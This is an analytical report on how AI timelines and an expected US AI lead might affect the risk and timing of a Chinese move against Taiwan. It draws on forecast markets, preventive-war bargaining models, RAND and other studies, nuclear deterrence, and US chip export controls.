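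| Powerful AI | Anthropic, as reported by Redwood Research | No precise test | Early 2027 (company's expectation) |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, September 2026 | The company's own goal | March 2028 (target) |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters | The easier of two sets of tests | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters | The harder set of tests | October 2032 |
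| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Invasion by end of 2027 | Polymarket traders, July 2026, via Orrery | A Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 13% |
| Invasion before 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025, 886 forecasters | A full-scale invasion | 10% |
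| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold, March 2026, 959 traders | At least 1,000 PLA personnel sent to take the main island | 32% |
| Invasion before 2035 | Metaculus, July 2025 | A full-scale invasion | 41% |
| Blockade | Metaculus, November 2025, 90 forecasters | A full-scale blockade | 40% before 2030, 70% before 2035 |
| Any major attack within six months | RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025, 18 forecasts | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | 1% |

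None of these questions asks about a quarantine, which CSIS analysts thought likelier in the near term than anything the table covers.

The long-range odds also depend on whether Beijing publicly renounces force. In Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 41 percent if China does not and 10 percent if it does. The forecasters probably regard such a promise as a sign that Beijing's intentions have changed, since the promise alone would hardly lower the odds that much.

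Specialists' estimates differ at least as much as the markets' do. Forecasters at Sentinel, a team that monitors global risks, put the chance of an attempted invasion by 2030 at 43 percent, with individual answers from 20 to 70 percent, according to a comment on the Manifold page. Few of the experts in the survey that McKinney and Harris cite thought an invasion likely. Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) expects the PLA to need a few more years, because newly appointed commanders still have to introduce a joint training system and learn to use the PLA's new equipment. ICDS (2026) adds that China's top general, whom Xi removed, had reportedly preferred 2035 to 2027 as the target for readiness. This assessment fits US officials' view that an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, but it offers little evidence about the early 2030s.

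### Why war might come first for reasons unrelated to AI

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that AI forecasters tend to treat any conflict with China as a conflict about AI, when Beijing has other reasons to fight. The post cites China's new landing barges and its exercises with civilian ferries, as well as the slower growth and ageing population that may weaken China later. Xi might also want unification as his legacy. He could therefore escalate before he or a successor pays serious attention to AGI.

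The post took its odds from Manifold, which then showed about a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Its writer, who claims no expertise on China, thought the first figure was a little high and had bet accordingly. The newer prices in the table are somewhat lower, but the argument still holds because it requires only a substantial risk of war in the years before AGI, and 32 percent before 2030 is substantial.

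The argument is weaker if AGI or superintelligence is close. Readers raised this in the comments, and the writer conceded that anyone fairly confident that the world will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give the post less weight. The writer adds that when many people expected AI to take off in 2027, it was reasonable to ignore wars unrelated to AI. The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates move its forecast dates earlier, which strengthens the readers' objection. Someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 has good reason to take the post seriously.

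The post also complains that AI forecasters rarely say whether they have allowed for a war, and notes that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts did not mention the possibility. The group's August update partly fixes this. The group admits that it had not been clear about what it was forecasting and that its members had been making different assumptions. Its dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down.

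The update does not mention war, but a war that cut off Taiwan's chips would presumably violate that assumption too. Kokotajlo's date therefore applies only if nothing of the kind happens. Even without a war, the real date could be later, because governments or companies might choose to slow down.

The post suggests that if war came first, leaders might recognise the importance of AGI during the fighting. This could lead to attacks on data centres and secret crash programmes, with little room for safety research.

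### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the length of the AI timeline matters. Suppose that war has a constant yearly rate *w* and the AI milestone a constant yearly rate *a*, and that neither affects the other. In any short period, the chance of war is *w* times the length of the period in years, and the chance of the milestone is *a* times the same length. When one of them finally happens, the chance that it is war is therefore

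*w* / (*w* + *a*).

A median date can be turned into an annual rate, *a*, if the rate is assumed to be constant. The chance that the milestone has not arrived after *t* years is then e^(−*at*). This chance is one half at the median date, so *a* = 0.693/*t* for a median *t* years away. A median two years away gives *a* = 0.347, and one eight years away gives *a* = 0.087.

This example uses *w* = 0.03, or roughly a 3 percent chance of war each year, as an illustration and not an estimate. If the median date for the milestone is two years away, the chance that war comes first is 0.03/0.377, or about 8 percent. If it is eight years away, the chance is 0.03/0.117, or about 26 percent, because there are more years in which war could start before the milestone.

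The published odds imply different values of *w* if the risk is spread evenly over time. RAND's figure of 1 percent in six months implies about 0.02 a year, even though it includes blockades. The November 2025 Metaculus odds for an invasion before 2028 imply about 0.05. Polymarket's price in July and Manifold's in March both imply about 0.10. The next table uses these rates and includes a column for a milestone 24 years away, which is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI.

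| Yearly rate of war | Milestone in 2 years | Milestone in 8 years | Milestone in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.03 | 8% | 26% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 54% | 78% |

*Chance that war comes before the milestone. All inputs are illustrative.*

If a milestone is two years away, it will probably come before a war, even at the highest estimated rate of war. If it is eight years away, the answer depends on which estimate of that rate is right. If it is 24 years away, war has close to an even chance of coming first at the lower rates and is more likely than not to come first at the higher ones. However, a constant rate is a doubtful assumption over such a long period, by the end of which Xi will be in his nineties.

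Constant rates are also wrong in the short run. They give an automated coder the same chance of arriving in every month, provided it has not arrived already, whereas most forecasters expect that chance to rise as AI improves. The effect on the result is modest. If the milestone were certain to arrive in exactly two years, the chance of war coming first at *w* = 0.03 would be about 6 percent instead of 8. At exactly eight years, it would be 21 percent instead of 26.

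A slowdown in AI would instead raise the chance that war comes first. If government restrictions moved the median time to the milestone from two years to four, that chance would rise from 8 to about 15 percent. A long blockade could also delay the milestone by cutting off chips, which would leave more time for an invasion.

### If the approach of AI changes the risk of war

The independence of the two events is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If Beijing sees the milestone coming, fears what the United States will do with it, and becomes three times as likely to attack, the yearly rate of war rises from 0.03 to 0.09. With the milestone still two years away, the chance that war comes first is then 0.09/0.437, or about 21 percent. The tripling, like the other inputs, is illustrative.

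In that case, war coming first is no longer a remote possibility even on a short AI timeline, which somewhat weakens the reply to the forum post. But two thirds of the risk now comes from Beijing's reaction to AI, whereas the post was about wars that would have happened without it.

Beijing could instead choose to wait, either because Chinese leaders expected AI to make a later operation easier or because they wanted to see how AI turned out. The rate might then fall to a third of its original value, or 0.01, and the chance of war coming first would be about 3 percent. With the same AI forecast and starting risk, that chance ranges from 3 to 21 percent depending on how Beijing responds to the AI progress it expects. None of the markets or surveys in the first table covers that response.

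## When does an expected shift in power lead a state to attack?

A state that expects to become much weaker may start a war even though a deal would leave both sides better off, because nothing can force its rival to keep the deal once the rival is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is the main theoretical reason for thinking that AI forecasts could cause a war. The declining state must expect a large and rapid shift in power, believe the forecast fairly strongly, and be able to stop the shift by force without unacceptable losses. An attack on Taiwan would probably not meet the last condition if its purpose were to stop American AI. Two researchers who applied the theory to AGI judged war unlikely, though other writers see more danger. All of these assessments rely on theory, exercises and judgement, because no state has yet attacked another to stop it developing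 AI.

### Why a deal can fail

War is costly, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked what could stop them. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. On average, fighting is worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker one. These add up to only 80, so the territory can be divided in many ways that leave both better off than a war would, such as a 60–40 split.

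Fearon concluded that strictly rational states could miss such a bargain for essentially two reasons. One is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate them, so the two may disagree about who would win. AI could widen the disagreement, because two governments could look at the same AI programmes and both expect to win. Satellites can count ships and missile launchers, but AI is much harder to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

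The other reason is the commitment problem. Suppose everyone knows that the weaker country's chance of winning a war will rise from 40 to 70 percent next year. It can offer a 60–40 split today and mean it, but next year it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to the old terms. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both countries would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war now to stop the shift in power it fears. A preemptive war, by contrast, responds to an attack that a government thinks is imminent.

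The rising state could try to buy off its rival in advance. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows why that may not be enough. The declining state wants at least as much as it could get by fighting now. The rising state can hand over only what it has now, so it must promise the rest for later. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising state is "certain to want to renege" on that promise.

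Powell finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks by states that would gain from striking first, and wars over things that affect future bargaining power. A war over Taiwan could be preventive, and it could also be of the third kind, because the island's chip factories mean that a concession over it today might change what each side could demand later.

### The condition for war

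The argument reduces to one inequality. Two states share a prize that yields a value of 1 in every period, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for good. The rising state's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period onwards. A war imposes a one-time loss of *c* on the declining state. The declining state values each period at *δ* times the one before, where *δ* is between 0 and 1, so owning the whole prize forever is worth 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, or 1/(1 − *δ*).

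If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − *p*₁. Attacking is therefore worth

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*.

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period onwards the rising state will leave it just enough to stop it from fighting, which is what a war would be worth to it by then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

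1 + *δ*[(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*].

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and collecting terms gives

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

The left side is the size of the shift, slightly reduced because it lies in the future. The right side is the cost of war, multiplied by a number that is very small when the state cares a lot about the future. A patient government is therefore more willing than a short-sighted one to fight a preventive war, because it gives more weight to the future losses it would avoid.

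If *δ* = 0.9, *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₂ = 0.7, the left side of the inequality is 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23 and the multiplier on the right is 0.01. The state then seems to prefer war at any cost below 23, which cannot be right because the whole prize is worth only 10 even if the state keeps it forever.

The mistake is to let the rising state demand more than the whole prize. The higher the declining state's cost of war, *c*, the more the rising state can take, and with these numbers it takes the whole prize once *c* reaches 3. Above that, waiting brings the declining state 1 now and nothing afterwards, while attacking brings 6 − *c*, so it attacks only if *c* is below 5. That is still a very high cost, equal to half the value of holding the prize forever.

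The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, and the same total change can cause a war if it happens quickly but not if it happens gradually. If the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 in ten equal steps, the left side for the first step is 0.9 × 0.43 − 0.40, or −0.013, and it becomes more negative with every later step. Attacking is then never worthwhile for the declining state, however small its losses from fighting would be, because the rising state can compensate it for each small loss of power.

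Uncertainty about the forecast also weakens the motive to attack. The next table assumes that the declining state will know by the next period whether the shift has happened. If the state gives the shift a 30 percent chance, for example, waiting through an expensive war scare is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × (6 − *c*), because the state keeps something later only if the shift does not happen. Attacking is worth 6 − *c*, which is larger when *c* is below about 3.3.

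| Chance of the shift | Highest cost at which war pays | Share of the prize's lasting value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 4.2 | 42% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10% | War never pays | – |

*Illustrative figures, with δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.7. A cost of 1 equals one period's value of the prize.*

A leader who thinks the shift in power is less than about 15 percent likely has no motive for war, however low its cost. Raising that estimate from 10 to 30 percent takes the leader from having no reason to fight to accepting a war that costs a third of everything at stake. Going from 30 percent to certainty has a smaller effect. The exact threshold depends on the inputs. If AI would give the rising state a decisive strategic advantage (*p*₂ = 1), the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so a leader who thinks such an advantage is very improbable still has no reason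 to fight over it.

### A war over Taiwan would not settle who leads in AI

In this model, war is decisive, so the winner keeps the prize and the shift in power no longer matters. But if China took Taiwan, the United States would still have its data centres, its researchers and the chips it had already bought. It could continue the AI programme that Beijing feared, probably with greater urgency and a larger military budget.

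The case for attacking therefore depends heavily on what China would be fighting for. A war for Taiwan itself might well be decisive, but Beijing should accept only losses smaller than the value it puts on the island. Beijing might accept enormous losses to make China secure against an overwhelmingly powerful United States, but taking Taiwan would not achieve that. Treating a war that could win only Taiwan as if it would also win that security makes an attack look much more attractive than it is.

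In a slightly changed version of the model, the value of attacking depends heavily on how long the attack delays the shift and how likely the shift is. Each side's share of the prize now follows its chance of winning, so the declining state receives 0.6 per period before the shift and 0.3 after it. With *δ* = 0.9, losing 0.3 in every future period is equivalent to losing 2.7 today, so an attack that was certain to prevent the shift forever would be worth 2.7. If the attack only delayed the shift by two periods, it would be worth 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.5. If the leader also thought there was only a 30 percent chance that the shift was coming, the attack would be worth about 0.15.

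The losses from an invasion would almost certainly be greater than that, though the losses from a cyberattack might not be. The length of the delay an attack could cause therefore matters as much as the size of the American lead Beijing expects.

The model also treats the shift in power as outside anyone's control. But the companies and governments behind an AI programme can slow it down, open it to inspection or share its benefits, and the declining state can try to catch up or steal the technology. The inequality leaves out these alternatives to war.

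### RAND's estimate

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. They work from a political question: if progress towards AGI continues quickly, what happens to stability between states? Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables they use. Most of them correspond to something in the model or to something missing from it:

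- The character of the expected shift in the balance of power. This covers the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₂ and how fast it opens.
- The effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, which the simple model takes for granted.
- The cost of those strategies, or *c*.
- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including the possibility that it will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

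The last variable is easy to overlook because, in the simple model, the rising state takes everything it can get. Governments don't always expect this of their rivals. Britain, for example, did not go to war to stop the United States from overtaking it.

Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion. In both versions, a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

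A likely reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to make an attack easier and more effective. A state that wants to prevent a rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger. For Taiwan, this finding somewhat weakens the most common fear, that Beijing would attack to stop the United States from reaching AGI first, because such an attack would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly. The country tempted to attack to preserve a monopoly would be the one that reached AGI first, probably the United States.

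The RAND analysis is based on judgement organised by a framework, so it puts no number on "low". Even a low probability of war between nuclear powers can be worrying. The analysis is more useful on what raises the risk. According to the passages Clark quotes, the odds of an attack are highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up. The ten-step version of the model gives the same result.

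Leaders might risk an attack if they also believed that force could prevent the shift without escalating to a general war. Otherwise the attack would cause the disaster they were trying to avoid.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI, because convincing leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful could make them more willing to attack. But advisers can also tell leaders how little an attack would achieve. To make that true, the RAND study recommends spreading AI development across many protected data centres with spare capacity, so that no single strike could stop it. Spreading out advanced chip factories in the same way would take much longer, because so many are in Taiwan.

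### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see a much greater danger of war, but only under certain assumptions. They are responding to people who want the United States to race to superintelligence with a programme like the Manhattan Project. Those people assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what China and Russia would do.

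Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Beijing and Moscow would then see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, and they would have to act before it was finished. They might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman call such attacks preemptive, but they would be preventive, because the threat lies in the future.

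They describe three conditions under which the United States could race without much risk of war, and they doubt each of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might conceal its progress, but a project on this scale would leave traces in electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
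- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. The race would then have to be so close that the United States had no spare time to make its system safe.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good criticism of the case for racing. Someone who says superintelligence would let America dominate China should not be surprised if China tries to stop it. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because Katzke and Futerman do not claim that the two assumptions are true. They also dismiss the first condition too quickly. American officials could race because they are wrong about China, while Chinese leaders remain unconvinced that superintelligence is near. Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public.

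It is also doubtful that the war could be kept limited. The American nuclear deterrent would still be intact at the moment of attack, and a leader who put survival first would have to consider it. Destroying factories in Taiwan might seem less dangerous than destroying data centres in the United States, but it would also do less to stop an AI project that already had its chips.

A rival might prefer theft to war. Katzke and Futerman note that a sophisticated state could steal a model's weights, the numbers that contain what an AI system has learned, and cheaply close much of the gap. They see a dilemma for the United States, because poor security would let rivals copy its work and erase its lead, while excellent security would deprive them of a way to keep up without fighting.

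Timing is a further difficulty for the argument, because a preventive war requires a shift slow enough for the rival to see coming but too fast for it to handle in any other way. A gradual shift gives other states time to respond in many ways, and in the model it removes the motive for war. A very sudden shift could be over before any state had decided to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects that an advance lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, whereas an unexpected jump could catch it unawares.

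### What war games and models can show

Katzke and Futerman support their argument with a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues about a race to superintelligence. Countries regularly came into direct military conflict when they fell behind. The game's designers thought such countries would probably feel justified in attacking, because no treaty protected their independence once another country deployed its AI. This is another form of the commitment problem, and Fearon's argument suggests that a treaty would help only if it gave the leading country a reason to keep it.

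A game like this can reveal moves that its designers had not considered and show how people reason when they believe they are losing. It cannot be used to estimate how often real governments would attack, because players lose nothing if their cities are destroyed. If the rules make superintelligence decisive, players also know that it is, while real leaders could only guess. Such a game starts near the top row of the table, where war is most attractive.

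In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how they defined the technology. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. The exercises do not show which beliefs real officials would hold in a crisis.

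Mathematical models have a similar limitation, because their results depend on what the modeller includes. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that neither built superintelligence and races only if it expects the other to do so. Reliable inspection could therefore make restraint possible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation. A modeller who leaves them out and counts only the military advantage will find a more dangerous race.

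*War Is in the Error Term* criticizes Fearon's approach more broadly, arguing that private information and commitment problems are necessary but not sufficient for war between rational states. Many rivals face them without fighting. Once these conditions are present, explaining why a particular war broke out resembles explaining why a coin came up heads. The inequality is therefore best read as a test of whether a state has a motive to attack. Failing the test is good reason to doubt a proposed route to war, but passing it does not make war likely.

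### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power affects both sides of the inequality. If it could, *p*₂ would be close to 1 and Beijing would have much to fear; otherwise, the shift would be much smaller. Nuclear weapons also raise *c* for any state that attacks another nuclear power.

Fearon doubts that AI will produce the kind of shift his 1995 argument requires. His paper on nuclear deterrence is one of five in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that people misunderstand what nuclear weapons changed, which is that a country can now destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea is tiny and poor beside the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American economic and military superiority has not forced it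 to give them up. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not by itself let one nuclear power conquer another.

To change this, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Even a brilliant AI system would struggle to estimate the plan's chance of success, because it would have no real data to use. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its control systems off any outside network. A cyberattack might disable those systems for a time, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

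Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or send them by undersea drone. He allows for one exception, AI that could control people's minds, but adds that nuclear weapons might then be far from the most serious problem.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's confidence rests on limits that a far more capable system might get around, so this is a fair warning against certainty. But a government deciding whether to start a war needs more than a bare possibility. In the worked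 example, it needs a probability of at least 7 to 15 percent, even if fighting does the attacker no harm.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen it. A cyberattack might fail to stop a rival's programme, and striking its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking AI dominance.

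The Cuban comparison is useful but imperfect. In 1962 American spy planes photographed missile sites under construction. A Chinese leader looking at an American data centre would have to infer what its computers might one day do, and his advisers could easily disagree. The case for war would be much stronger if the evidence were as clear as those photographs.

Nuclear deterrence protects China and the United States much better than it protects Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, Beijing therefore has much less reason to fear for its survival, but Taiwan remains in dispute. He says AI could help attackers seize or defenders hold territory that a nuclear power does not regard as vital. In one of his examples, China uses AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. US bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese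 missiles.

If several countries have AGI, Fearon guesses that defenders will gain more. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can find them and more accurate weapons can hit them, and a fleet crossing a strait would be at least as exposed. That could give Beijing a reason to invade Taiwan before the island's defenses improve, even if AI never threatened China itself. However, Beijing would then be fighting only for the island, so it should accept much smaller losses. Building new weapons and training soldiers to use them also takes time, which tends to spread the shift over several years and weaken the motive for war.

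AI might also make governments less confident about any complicated operation. A navy about to cross the strait could not be sure its orders and maps would still work if hackers might have entered its command systems. Fearon thinks this could make peace slightly more likely if both sides faced the same problem. If one side were much better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses, peace would become less likely, at least for a while.

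In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that leaders may attack if they fear a rival will soon be able to disarm them, even if a disarming strike is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous situation would be a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster, more open race could help by giving everyone similar expectations. Miles Brundage expects a faster race to make matters worse, because competitors will neglect safety.

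Openness would reduce the risk of a war caused by private information. It would do less to solve the commitment problem, and could make that problem worse if it showed clearly that one side was about to pull ahead.

Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if a leader believes AI has improved its odds of success. He worries more about a severe crisis or the opening days of a war, when each side fears that the other may strike first. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that an AI race would add to existing tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. This could happen even if neither government had decided that AI was worth fighting over.

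## Would an expected American AI lead push Beijing to move early?

An expected American lead could push Beijing to move early if Chinese leaders came to think that the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage in AI and that cutting off Taiwan's chips would prevent that. Chinese officials describe AI as a contest between great powers, and one minister has named American models as threats. But neither Xi nor his ministers are publicly known to have called AGI imminent or tied it to a date for taking Taiwan. American export controls have somewhat strengthened the case for an early attack, because they reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. The evidence on Beijing's beliefs comes from speeches, plans and specialists' readings of them, so it shows what officials want others to hear more reliably than what they think.

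### The closing-window argument

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick set out the argument in August 2025. They did not predict a war, but thought Beijing might come to see an attack as its best option. For that to happen, Chinese leaders would have to hold four beliefs at once:

- A decisive advance in AI is near. Many American policymakers already think so, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect that rapid progress in American laboratories and harsher talk from Washington could persuade Chinese leaders too.
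- The United States will get there first. Chinese laboratories were only a few months behind in 2025, but a shortage of chips was holding them back. DeepSeek, one of the best known, had to delay a model because it lacked compute.
- Taiwan's chips keep America ahead, because American designers such as Nvidia rely on TSMC to make them.
- War is better than falling behind. A successful attack could achieve unification and level the AI race at the same time.

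Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite Beijing's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which American manufacturers need, as a sign that it is willing to escalate. They also think this economic leverage may fade, leaving Beijing with fewer ways to respond short of force.

The motive they describe would weaken as TSMC's Arizona plants took over work now done in Taiwan. The plants began making advanced chips in 2025, and TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to expanding them. Many of those chips still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, which turns finished silicon into a usable component. The American effort to become less dependent on Taiwan could therefore make the years before it succeeds more dangerous. However, the factories will open one at a time over many years, so Beijing's opportunity won't end at a single moment.

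The argument also works only if Beijing expects AGI around the late 2020s or early 2030s. Chinese leaders would have no reason to hurry if they expected it within a year, because most of the chips needed to build it would already be in American data centres. The same is true if they expected it in 2040, because American factories would probably have stopped depending on Taiwan long before then.

Since Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most in any decision on Taiwan, AI is at most an additional reason for war. It might persuade a leader already close to attacking, but it would have little effect on others. It also does not favour an invasion over a blockade, since either could stop chips from leaving the island.

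### How export controls weaken the silicon shield

Taiwan's leaders sometimes argue that the world's need for the island's chips protects it. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes this "silicon shield" as resting on both China's and the United States' dependence on the chips. China would damage its own economy by attacking, and the United States would have a strong reason to intervene.

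Taiwan's "silicon shield" deterred China most when China and the United States both bought their best chips from the same Taiwanese factories. According to Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis*, TSMC supplied nearly all of both countries' compute until recent years. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and China would lose little if TSMC stopped making chips that China can't buy.

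Suppose, for illustration, that China adds 30 units of computing power a year and that 25 of them come from Taiwan. If an attack destroyed Taiwan's factories, China would lose 25 units a year. Now suppose that export controls cut the supply from Taiwan to 5 units, while Chinese factories raise their output from 5 to 10. China would then lose only 5 units a year from the same attack, while America's loss would be unchanged. The controls also halve the computing power China adds each year, which widens the American lead and gives Beijing more reason to slow its rival. They therefore reduce China's loss from an attack and increase its possible benefit.

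This weakens the shield but does not remove it. The controls target advanced AI chips, so an invasion would still cut China off from the many other chips it buys from Taiwan for phones, cars and machinery. The American half of the shield may even be growing stronger. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation between the United States and Taiwan on AI chips could deepen American interest in the island's security. Whether that deters Beijing depends on whether it expects the United States to fight for its own chip supply, which the controls on sales to China do not reduce.

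### Chip sales to China in late 2026

President Trump loosened the restrictions in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, part of the older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department set in January. Exports could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, each buyer had to pass checks, and a 25 percent tariff applied to chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

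On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper data-centre products there in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason for the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

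Chinese companies have always had more access to chips than official sales suggest. Some have rented chips abroad, and others have obtained smuggled ones. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Each chip that Chinese companies get this way gives China a little more to lose from a war over Taiwan. If the November rule works, it will therefore weaken the shield further.

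Beijing has also been turning chips away. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several of China's largest internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 in recent months. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese officials want the country's companies to use domestic processors.

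Beijing's refusal of the chips is probably the most telling evidence of what it believes, because it meant accepting slower progress now for a stronger chip industry later. A government that expected to lose a decisive race within two years would have good reason to accept every useful chip it could get, so the refusal suggests that Beijing expects a long competition. The refusal is less reassuring about Taiwan, because a China that makes its own chips has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwan's chip industry. It also limits how far Washington could restore the shield by selling China more chips, since that works only if Beijing is willing to depend on them.

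Trump has suggested that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. American officials who want such sales can argue that they keep China dependent on Taiwan. Opponents can reply that the chips would help Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones. Both effects would give China less reason to attack early.

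### What Chinese leaders have said about AGI

Translation makes the record harder to read. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a much more modest goal. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* notes that the term has appeared in Chinese plans since 2017 and prefers the modest translation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, accepts that reading for 2017 but not for the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Beijing listed AGI separately from general-purpose models in that plan. Beijing said China should "explore pathways" towards AGI and left AGI out of the plan's executive summary.

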